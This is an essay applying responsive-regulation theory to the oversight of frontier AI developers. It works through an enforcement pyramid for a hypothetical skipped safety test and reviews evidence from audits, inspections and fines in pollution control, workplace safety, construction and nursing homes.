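A reputation for toughness can also be partly bluff. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found that courts imposed trivial fines, so inspectors talked about the humiliation of a court appearance instead. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such bluffing would work for long in a country as litigious as the United States. AI developers have excellent lawyers, and if an oversight body tried to withdraw a model and lost in court, other developers would quickly learn that the body's strongest threat was weaker than it looked.

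Harsher sanctions are also not always better. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, accepts that his claim about tough sanctions fails in important contexts where the final sanction is violent. A fine or a ban on a model is not violent, but his concession means that the claim is not a general law.

### A pyramid for a frontier developer

Suppose the oversight body in the invented case had a full range of powers, and its evaluator found the test results missing five days before the release. The body might proceed as follows.

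| Step | What the body does | Moves up if | Moves down if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private query | Asks why the results are missing and when the developer will run the test | The developer gives no answer within a day, or refuses to test before release | The evaluator sees valid results, which closes the case |
| 2. Written warning | Names the broken commitment and sets a deadline | The deadline passes | The developer runs the test and hands over the records |
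| 3. Binding plan | Gets the developer to sign up to dated corrections, which outside evaluators check | The developer misses a date or misleads the evaluators | The next release goes through with every promised test complete |
| 4. Public notice and fine | Publishes the breach and charges a fine that grows each day | The developer still refuses, or breaks the same commitment at its next release | The developer complies, which stops the fine growing and returns it to step 3 |
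| 5. Restricted release | Limits the model to approved customers | The developer breaks the restriction, or tests reveal a serious danger that its safeguards don't contain | Outside tests show that the safeguards work |
| 6. Withdrawal | Orders the developer to stop offering the model | | The developer fixes the fault and outside evaluators confirm it, which allows a restricted release |

Most cases should end at the first step, and this one probably would. The engineer has already explained what happened, and the developer may run the test. If someone had instead filed an earlier model's results under the new model's name, a friendly query would make little sense, and the body could reasonably start with a public notice and a fine.

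Each step takes time, and a developer could use that time to release the model. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss this problem, citing Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that firms can gain by resisting at first and negotiating later, even when compliance would be worth its cost. Penalties that rise with delay reduce that gain. But with five days left, the body would also have to pause the release during the talks.

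The steps respond to broken commitments, not to every risk a developer takes. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers some theoretical support for this. In its model of a race between AI developers, punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off. Letting developers make binding safety pledges and punishing those that break them led to good outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considered. A real developer could still promise very little, so a legislature would probably have to set some minimum commitments.

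### When only a warning or a ban remains

Without steps 3, 4 and 5, the body can only warn the developer or withdraw the model. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, no official will withdraw it over one late test. Ayres and Braithwaite found this problem in agencies whose only effective power was to suspend or revoke a licence. They compare that power to the death penalty for rape, which led juries to acquit men they would otherwise have convicted.

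A rough example shows how much the middle steps matter. Suppose the body already knows about the missing test, and running it would cost the developer $200 million in delayed sales. Withdrawal would cost the developer $5 billion, but the developer thinks the chance of it is only 1%, so its expected loss is $50 million and it ignores the warning. A fine a tenth as large, $500 million, that the body would impose half the time carries an expected loss of $250 million, which is enough to change the developer's decision.

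AI regulators may have particular trouble justifying severe penalties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that even a good governance system can only reduce risk, which makes a stringent penalty for an isolated failure hard to defend. Regulators often settle for requiring the firm to correct its practices going forward. A binding plan does this while ensuring that the developer faces consequences if it fails again.

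Britain tried to add the missing steps by statute. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes the two government reviews that preceded the legislation. The Hampton review in 2005 recommended that all regulators target their inspections according to risk, supplemented by some random ones. The Macrory review in 2006 found that many regulators had no severe sanction to back up their persuasion. They could often prosecute, but courts imposed fines too low to deter a firm that weighed the costs and benefits of complying.

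The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 allowed ministers to give particular regulators a set of civil sanctions that don't require a prosecution. These include fixed fines for minor offences, variable fines for more serious ones, and orders to correct a fault or repair the damage. A regulator can also issue a stop notice, which halts a harmful activity until the firm fixes it, or accept an enforcement undertaking, which is a firm's binding promise. These sanctions are close to the middle steps in the table. Firms can appeal to a tribunal against the penalties and orders.

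The Macrory review's sanctions let a regulator respond to what a firm does, whereas the Hampton review's targeting relies on predicting which firms will cause trouble. Baldwin and Black thought Hampton's approach had perhaps displaced responsive regulation in British central government. They warned that risk-based systems concentrate on familiar dangers and can miss new ones, which is a serious weakness for a regulator monitoring AI models, since these acquire abilities nobody predicted.

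### Third parties as watchdogs and enforcers

The conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture the regulator. In the Australian study, agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw a few firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Either productive cooperation or capture could explain this pattern. Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating staff and limiting their discretion, but this also makes cooperation harder. The problem is extreme for AI regulators because they oversee so few firms.

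Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the dealings between regulator and firm. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If officials let a serious violation pass, the group can expose them or take the firm to court itself. Firms may try to capture the group too, so rival groups must be able to compete to replace it. Trade unions are the clearest example. An elected safety representative accompanies the inspector around the workplace, reads the report, and can act if the inspector does nothing.

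John Braithwaite has come to regard third-party participation as essential. His *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation without it. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he credits coal miners' unions with leading the innovations and worker inspections that cut mining deaths more than a hundredfold during the 20th century. Mining technology also changed enormously in that time, so the unions' contribution is hard to judge.

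An association of power companies might be a good third party for the test in the invented case. Ayres and Braithwaite don't require a group to be selfless, and even suggest that car rental firms could defend the public's interest in reliable cars. Power companies would want the test done and would understand its results. But those results might help an attacker, and the developer would object to sharing trade secrets with several outsiders. Access could be limited to a few security-cleared experts, but that would make the group easier to capture and harder to replace. The group would also need money for technical staff, since Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism fails when the weaker party lacks expertise or power. Baldwin and Black add that critics expect disputes over who represents the public, gridlock in negotiations, and groups that turn into "shadow regulators". *Media and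 responsible AI governance* (2025) models a looser arrangement, in which commentators can investigate either AI developers or the regulators who are supposed to police them.

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky also wanted third parties to do some of the enforcing. Gunningham and Grabosky's pyramid, as Baldwin and Black describe it, has three sides, one for the state, one for bodies such as trade associations and professions, and one for companies. If the state has no suitable sanction, enforcement can continue on another side. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a developer that skips tests, or a large customer might cancel its contract. This could help bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI, which have no sanctions of their own. But it requires several organisations to share information and agree on what the developer did wrong, which confidentiality agreements could prevent.

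Braithwaite accepted much of this. He added a pyramid of "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator gradually brings in other organisations. He originally proposed it for poor countries whose governments struggle to confront large corporations. He also added a pyramid of supports, which rewards firms for exceeding the standard and uses them to help other firms improve. Colin Scott, who had criticised the theory for concentrating on the state, later substantially revised that criticism in light of Braithwaite's emphasis on collaboration.

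### Firms and regulators that don't fit the pyramid

The pyramid assumes that a firm's behaviour depends on what the regulator does. Baldwin and Black point out that competition or an industry's culture often matters more. If research shows that a certain type of firm ignores advice, starting with advice wastes time. They argue that, besides a firm's compliance record, a regulator should respond to the firm's attitudes and ways of thinking, the institutions around the regulator, the way different tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these.

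Braithwaite moved some way towards this view. As Baldwin and Black report, he later suggested that regulators should negotiate with "virtuous" firms, deter calculating ones, and take licences away from incompetent or irrational ones. He still wanted every case to begin with negotiation. His fieldwork supports that caution, since nursing home inspectors who decided that a manager was hopeless sometimes saw her behave responsibly a month later. With so few frontier developers, a regulator can study each one closely, which strengthens the case for tailoring its approach. But misjudging one developer would also matter more than misjudging one nursing home.

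Regulators also differ in how easily they can detect violations. Baldwin and Black interviewed British officials in seven areas of environmental and agricultural enforcement in 2005. Fisheries inspectors had to cover a long coastline, could check only a tiny share of catches, and relied on fishermen to report the rest, many of whom under-reported. A regulator can't escalate in response to violations it doesn't detect. An AI oversight body that relies on a developer's own logs has much the same problem, and adding more steps to its enforcement pyramid won't solve it.

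Responsibility was often split between agencies as well, so firms received confused messages about which agency wanted what. The same could easily happen to an AI developer if the AI Office in Brussels sent it a friendly query about an incident for which California's attorney general was already preparing a lawsuit. The developer would have good reason to let its lawyers handle both, and the AI Office would learn little. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) recommends that AI regulators adopt five tasks from Black and Baldwin's work: detecting violations, developing responses, enforcing them, assessing whether they worked, and changing them if they didn't. Assessing whether responses worked will be difficult while nobody agrees on how to measure AI safety.

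Another objection, from Karen Yeung, is that the pyramid is unfair because it punishes a lack of cooperation more than it punishes harm. A developer that carelessly lets thieves copy a dangerous model but apologises and cooperates could escape with a warning, while another pays a large fine for stubbornly refusing to file a form. Ayres and Braithwaite want legislatures to cap the sanction for each offence and courts to hear appeals. These limits would protect the second developer but wouldn't prevent leniency towards the first. A regulator could set a minimum response for serious harm, but firms might then be slower to admit it.

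### Penalties that lack political support

Christine Parker's *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) describes a problem that better-designed sanctions can't solve. She studied how Australia's competition regulator dealt with cartels, in which rival companies agree to fix prices. Responsive regulation relies partly on moral criticism, so the regulator tells managers they did wrong as well as penalising them. If politicians and the public don't regard the offence as serious, managers see the criticism as unfair. They may then comply less in the long run, and large firms lobby to weaken the regulator. Parker argues that most regulators will avoid this conflict by enforcing the law too softly to be effective.

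AI regulators could easily fall into this trap. A skipped test usually harms nobody, so a large fine for it can look like a punishment for bad paperwork. A state attorney general who imposes such a fine while the federal government is trying to override state AI laws could also give the developer a new argument for overriding them.

Braithwaite's later remarks suggest partial replies. He told The Regulatory Review that the number of prosecutions predicts compliance poorly, but that prosecutions make a critical contribution when they encourage more careful discussion lower in the pyramid. A regulator could therefore save its penalties for a few cases that the public will understand, such as a developer that lied about a test. Braithwaite also observed that crises increase the demand for regulation, so political support may well arrive after the kind of AI disaster that an oversight body exists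 to prevent. Third parties might build support earlier. If a power company says publicly that it wanted the test, the penalty looks less like excessive concern with paperwork. These approaches don't help much when the government itself opposes enforcement.

### When the first failure may be catastrophic

Baldwin and Black also report the objection that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may need to start at the higher levels instead of working up from the bottom. A private query comes too late, for example, if a released model can already help amateurs black out a city.

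Braithwaite describes starting with persuasion as a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions. In *Simple Solutions to Complex Catastrophes*, his 2024 book on climate change, war, epidemics and financial crises, he gives priority to simple institutions that stop one catastrophe from setting off another, and adds further measures where they help. This argument supports prevention but doesn't establish when a regulator should abandon persuasion with a particular firm.

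A better reply comes from the regulators that *Responsive Regulation* (1992) calls "benign big guns". Drug and vehicle safety regulators could refuse to let a product onto the market, and they hardly ever prosecuted anyone. They could be patient with a company because its product stayed off the market in the meantime. An AI oversight body could similarly keep a model off the market until it sees the test results, while treating the missing test as an honest mistake. This also addresses a concern about fairness. Baldwin and Black cite Kristina Murphy as arguing that regulators should try persuasion first where possible, because firms that feel fairly treated are more willing to comply.

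In the invented case, a month's delay still costs the developer $200 million, and it will feel like punishment whatever the regulator calls it. A standing rule against releasing any model without the results would help, because a delay would then not imply an accusation. The regulator would also be less tempted to waive the rule for a friendly firm.

Holding back a model's release does not stop the developer from using it internally or thieves from copying it before launch. The hold must also come before the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once the weights are public, anyone can download and run a copy, and no later order can recall them all. The most severe step in the pyramid would then have almost no effect on that model, although the regulator could still restrict the developer's next one.

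## What controlled experiments on inspections and audits found

Responsive regulation relies on inspectors finding faults and firms correcting them. Ordinary records can't easily show whether inspections cause the corrections, because inspectors choose whom to visit and often pick firms that are already in trouble. Some researchers have therefore worked with regulators that chose which firms to inspect by lottery. If the groups are large enough, the chosen firms are on average like the rest, so a later difference between them is probably due to the inspections.

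Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on inspections or audits of AI developers. With half a dozen frontier firms, random assignment would put about three in each group, and one unusual company could decide the result. The available evidence comes from factories, other workplaces, laboratory games and a group of day-care centres. It bears on who should choose and pay AI auditors, whether more inspections help when there is no credible penalty, and whether small fines can weaken a sense of duty.

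### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different way of hiring auditors would make their reports more honest.

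The existing rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from checking the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

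The experiment covered all 473 factories that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
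- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. The table shows the results for airborne particles from boilers. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
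|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old-system audits falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a standard error of 4 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, where their incentives were different.

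Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But the bonuses started on the same date for every audit in the new system, so something else that changed at the time could explain the jump. The changes probably depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

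### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

The Illinois law on AI audits lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The law bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but that doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year.

A legislature could instead charge developers a levy and have a public body assign the auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of them may already work for the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs, as they would with AI. The researchers accept that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations but, given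 recent American experience, doubt that reputation alone keeps reports honest.

Repeat readings may be the easiest part to copy. Suppose a developer submits 50 safety-test results and outside evaluators rerun 10 of them at random. The evaluators have a 20% chance of picking a false result if there is only one, and a 69% chance of picking at least one if there are five. But if a developer passed off an earlier model's results as a new model's, a rerun would expose this only if the two models performed differently.

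Rerunning an AI test is easier in one respect than remeasuring a factory's emissions, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while emissions change from day to day. Evaluators would still need the right version of the model and the developer's exact test set-up, and some results would vary between runs even then. Gujarat's engineers and auditors used the same equipment and standard procedures, which AI evaluators mostly lack.

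An oversight body could also run its own experiment by announcing that it will rerun some kinds of test but not others, then secretly checking both and comparing how accurate the original results were. The comparison would work best the first time. In Gujarat, some evidence suggested that auditors who encountered a repeat reading at an old-system factory became more accurate at other old-system factories, presumably because they realised that someone might check those too.

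Even under the improved audit system, about 30% of factories filed no report in each of the two years, much as before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. An AI audit scheme that developers can decline to join could likewise miss the firms with the most to hide.

### What factories did after honest audits

Honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread.) A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

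The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large, so the true effect could easily be zero. Nearly all the improvement came from the factories that polluted most.

The way the regulator penalized violations could explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. This explanation fits deterrence theory, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting, because penalties were not randomly assigned and the dirtiest factories may simply have had cheaper ways to cut pollution.

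If the same pattern holds in AI, independent audits would mostly discourage the violations that a regulator is known to punish. Developers might stop inventing test results but still run tests late. An honest audit sent to a body that can't punish anyone could change developers' behavior only through bad publicity or lost customers, and the Gujarat experiment didn't test either of those effects.

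### Doubling the number of inspections

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled how often government inspectors visited some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the same title. Compliance rose only slightly.

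Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The researchers then used the experiment's results to model how factories respond to inspections. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model, while the small rise in compliance was measured directly in the experiment.

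Penalties probably matter too. If a regulator usually responds to modest violations with a letter, doubling inspections may mostly produce more letters. Extra visits achieved little in this experiment even though the regulator could close factories. That is a poor sign for AI bodies that cannot impose penalties, although they would at least choose whom to inspect.

The Gujarat result suggests that taking away inspectors' discretion can make inspections less effective, although discretion also lets an inspector leave a friend alone. Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator would mainly use its discretion to choose which models, tests and records to examine. An evaluator who can drop a routine check to follow up a suspicious gap will probably find more problems than one working through a fixed list. Some random checks would still be useful, because the regulator's choices can only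 be as good as its information, which the researchers found to be poor in Gujarat.

### Workplace safety inspections in the United States

Inspections had a clearer effect in California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. If inspections had no effect, a difference in injuries that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a difference in costs that large less than 1% of the time.

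Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years. The study found no significant effect on jobs, payroll or sales, but its estimate of the effect on sales was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a fairly serious loss remained possible.

Levine also explained that the researchers counted compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms keep for the safety regulator because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise. After the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An AI oversight body could face the same problem if a developer reported twice as many incidents after an inspection. The developer may have become more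 dangerous or may just be reporting more honestly, and the body would need another source of information to tell which.

The California study was not quite a true experiment, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its firms and had to find comparison firms afterwards. The Department of Labor's review of the same title therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

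The same researchers later studied a federal programme whose lottery they could fully reconstruct. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The sample covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

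Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the workplaces the lottery picked. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 4%. They also visited about a quarter of the others within the following three years, which makes any difference between the two groups harder to detect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The lower figure deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the researchers had committed to reporting it before they did the analysis. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but perhaps fewer than the California study suggested.

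This research also casts doubt on using a firm's record to decide where to inspect. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) argue that the workplaces with the worst histories aren't always the most dangerous today or the most likely to improve. They estimate that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting those with the highest predicted current injuries would have prevented nearly as many. But their models were trained on data from tens of thousands of workplaces. An AI regulator has no comparable data and would have to rely on its officials' judgment.

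### Whether inspections can work without penalties

All these firms faced a regulator that could punish them, so none of the experiments shows what inspections achieve without the threat of penalties. The American results give some reason to think that penalties aren't the only reason inspections work. Ayres and Braithwaite complained that the federal safety regulator's small fines in the 1980s annoyed firms without frightening them, yet its inspections in the 2000s seem to have reduced injuries. Levine suggests that injuries may have fallen because firms fixed violations, learned from the inspector or became more aware of hazards.

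But an inspection may also benefit the employer, because fewer injuries save money. Levine roughly estimates that an inspection saves employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, including indirect costs such as lost production.

An AI developer that runs a test it had skipped bears the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed. UK AISI and CAISI can't impose penalties, so they are likely to have the most influence when they find something the developer would want to fix anyway, such as a safeguard that customers could easily get round. They will probably have the least when the fix is to postpone a valuable release. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) leaves open whether monitoring without financial consequences reduces pollution, and cites education research in which incentives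 accounted for much of the effect of monitoring programmes.

### Inspecting firms according to their record

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played the firms. They tested Harrington's scheme, which inspects past violators more heavily, against ordinary random inspection and a scheme that moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random and lets them out only if they comply.

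Ordinary random inspection produced the most compliance, and the scheme with random entry needed the fewest inspections. Harrington's scheme fell in between. Schemes that depend on a firm's record are therefore useful mainly when inspectors are scarce. An AI regulator with six firms to watch, and possibly catastrophic violations to prevent, may do better to inspect all of them heavily, even though this takes more inspections.

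Cason and Gangadharan's participants broadly behaved as Harrington's model predicts. They violated more often when compliance was expensive and when returning to the lightly inspected group was difficult. But their behaviour changed less sharply than it would have if everyone had calculated the best strategy. In the model, a small change in costs can switch a firm from compliance to violation, whereas real people make mistakes and respond more gradually. A regulator that sets a penalty just above the theoretical threshold should therefore expect some violations.

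The participants played for modest sums, without lawyers, investors or a reputation to protect. A large company might calculate more carefully, or its departments might disagree and make it behave less consistently than a single player.

### Small fines and the sense of duty

Deterrence theory assumes that a fine can only make a violation less attractive. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

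Late collections rose at the centres with the fine and eventually reached about twice their earlier level. They didn't return to the earlier level when the centres dropped the fine after about three months.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and then learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. Or they may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

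The first explanation applies only partly to AI laws, which already state their maximum fines. But developers don't know how often officials will impose fines. If a regulator first responds to a skipped test with a token fine, other developers will get some idea of how it treats such violations. A regulator that has never fined anyone might do better to wait for a case that justifies a serious penalty.

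The second explanation is more worrying for cooperative enforcement. Suppose a team runs a safety test because its members think releasing an untested model would be wrong. If the state fines developers $1 million for skipping the test, and the delay from running it would cost $200 million, a manager can start to treat the fine as a fee for releasing on time. Engineers who object would then be arguing about cost instead of whether the release is wrong. Dropping the fine later might not bring back the old attitude, as happened at the day-care centres.

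Ten centres is a small sample, however, and parents may respond to fines differently from companies. Many managers already treat regulatory penalties as a cost, so they may feel less guilt for a fine to remove. The day-care fine also carried almost no blame, whereas a regulator can publish its findings, demand that the developer run the test and charge more for the next violation. Even so, a fine that lets the developer release the model untested comes close to selling permission to skip the test. An order to run the test before release avoids this, because the developer can't pay to get out of it.

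## What statistical studies and surveys of regulated firms found

Regulators sometimes randomly choose which firms to inspect, but few would randomly assign firms to friendly or harsh inspectors. The evidence on enforcement style therefore comes mostly from official records and from questionnaires that managers and inspectors filled in. These studies cover real firms, often hundreds of them, operating as usual. But the firms and regulators chose how to behave, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

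### How harsh enforcement can look harmful

Suppose a regulator oversees 80 careful factories that each commit one violation a year and 20 careless ones that each commit ten. It fines the careless factories, and their violations fall to six each. Each fine has prevented four violations a year, but the fined factories still commit six times as many per factory as the others. A researcher who compared only the two groups would conclude that fines make firms worse. Friendliness would also seem to work, because inspectors tend to be nicest to firms that give them no trouble.

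Selection can also make inspections look more effective than they are. A factory that happens to have several accidents in one year is likely to attract inspectors, but it would probably have had fewer the next year even without an inspection. In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Scholz and Gray studied American manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985 and found that injury rates tend to return to normal on their own over a few years. Comparing injuries before and after an inspection would attribute that change to the inspection.

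Researchers can reduce these errors by tracking changes within each firm, by controlling for its past record, or by finding something that changed the regulator's behaviour without otherwise affecting the firm. These methods don't correct for bias in survey answers. A manager who has just paid a fine is unlikely to describe the regulator as cooperative, however the inspector behaved.

### Friendly inspectors on North Carolina building sites

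North Carolina requires builders to stop soil from washing off their sites into streams. For *A Report Card on Urban Erosion and Sedimentation Control in North Carolina*, Burby, Kaiser and colleagues studied 128 active construction projects, chosen at random in nine parts of the state. Builders had never installed 30% of the measures in their approved plans, and 51% of the measures were poorly maintained. A third of the sites were losing large amounts of soil.

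According to Robert Paterson, who worked on the study reported in Stormwater Center's *Enforcing Sediment Regulations in North Carolina*, sites were more likely to comply if their inspector preferred to talk problems through and got strict only with builders who refused to cooperate. Experienced inspectors also got better results. Compliance with the maintenance rules was 15% better where officials had met the builders before work began, and about 15% better again where an engineer or similar professional had to oversee the design.

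The researchers partly avoided the selection problem by measuring each inspector's general philosophy of enforcement instead of how he treated a particular site, so an inspector who was harsh only because a site was terrible would not have counted as harsh. But areas with easygoing inspectors might also have had better builders, and a sample from nine places can't rule that out.

Strict inspectors also had very little to threaten builders with. State and local officials carried out more than 57,000 inspections in a year and imposed 182 fines, about one for every 310 inspections, possibly because a court case had put the legality of the fines in doubt. The average builder saved almost $8,000 by not installing everything in the plan. At that rate, a site inspected every month for a year had less than a 4% chance of a fine, so the fine would have had to exceed $200,000 to cancel the saving.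 Builders who broke the rules presumably faced a higher chance of a fine, but probably not high enough to explain why they installed 70% of the measures. The study therefore compared friendly inspectors with strict ones who had no credible penalty, and strict inspectors with a credible penalty might have done better.

Local programmes could order work to stop, a serious threat to builders with loans and crews to pay, but state offices could not. Local programmes also inspected more often and spent twice as long reviewing each plan. About 40% of their sites had installed everything in the plan, compared with 30% of state sites, but with only 84 local and 44 state sites, chance alone could explain the gap. Burby and Paterson (1993), in *Improving compliance with state environmental regulations*, also concluded that moving enforcement up to state level doesn't necessarily improve compliance.

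Burby and Paterson found that cooperation helped much more with performance standards, which set a result, than with specification standards, which say exactly what to build. A builder told to put a fence along a particular line only has to do it, but one told to keep soil on the site has to work out how, and an inspector with 20 years' experience can help. The early rules on frontier AI mostly set results, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, so advice from an oversight body could be a good deal of help to developers who are trying to comply. It would help less in the invented case of the skipped test, where the developer knew exactly what it had promised to do.

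### Relations with regulators at American chemical plants

Earnhart and Glicksman's *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (2015) is the most detailed comparison of the two styles. They sent a survey about dealings with regulators to all 1,003 American chemical plants with the relevant permits to discharge wastewater into rivers and other surface water. Of these, 267 completed most of the survey, and 215 gave enough information for the full analysis.

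Each plant got a score from 0 to 7, with one point for each sign of a cooperative relationship:

- The plant called the relationship generally cooperative.
- It said that the regulator always treated it fairly.
- It usually dealt with the same official.
- It had not appealed to the official's supervisor.
- It had not asked an elected politician for help.
- Its usual regulator was the state, not the more distant federal agency.
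- It was always likely to let inspectors in unannounced.

Earnhart and Glicksman then compared the scores with how often each plant audited its own compliance between 1999 and 2001. Each extra point was associated with about 24% more audits. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the implied 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4% to 49%. The typical plant audited itself once a year, but a few did so weekly.

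Earnhart and Glicksman tested whether plants that frequently audit themselves get on well with regulators because they are well run. They used two facts that should affect a plant's relationship with its regulator without directly affecting its audits: how long its state had run the permit system and how many inspections the plant had received two years earlier. They found no sign that plants' diligence was producing the good relationships, but with 215 plants the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect.

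Nearly all the plants had good relations with their regulators. The average score was 6, and only 3% called the relationship generally coercive. So the study mostly compares very friendly relationships with slightly less friendly ones, and it provides little evidence about a regulator that fines firms without warning. It also counts audits rather than pollution, although Earnhart had found in earlier work that more audits led to better compliance.

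In the researchers' preferred estimates, plants with more federal inspections in the previous year conducted fewer self-audits. The researchers suggest that plants saw federal inspectors as heavy-handed. But only about one plant in 25 had a federal inspection in a given year, so a few unusual plants could account for the result.

### Trust in Australian nursing homes

*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) examined 410 Australian nursing homes that the government had inspected in 1987. Inspectors were stricter with homes that seemed untrustworthy and at risk of providing poor care, a clear case of the selection problem. The study measured whether compliance improved after an inspection, so a bad home could count as a success if it got better. Homes improved more when their managers felt that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

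Compliance also depended on the inspection team's attitude. It rose significantly after visits by teams that disapproved of a fault while treating the manager with respect, and fell after visits by teams that treated managers as bad people. The change in compliance after visits by tolerant teams, which hardly criticised anyone, was between the two. Disapproval helped most when the manager and the team already depended on each other, and made no difference when they had no such connection.

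These results fit Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin by assuming good faith. But they come from one of the theory's authors, and managers who were already fixing problems may have been both easier to trust and more likely to improve. Nursing homes are also small enough that a director who feels ashamed after an inspection can change the night staff's routine the next day, while an embarrassed engineer at an AI developer may have no say over the release date.

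In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the 410 chief executives of the same group of homes about the chance of getting caught, the chance of punishment and how severe the punishment would be. They then compared the answers with official compliance records. Homes whose executives thought they would get caught complied somewhat better. Beliefs about the likelihood or severity of punishment made no detectable difference.

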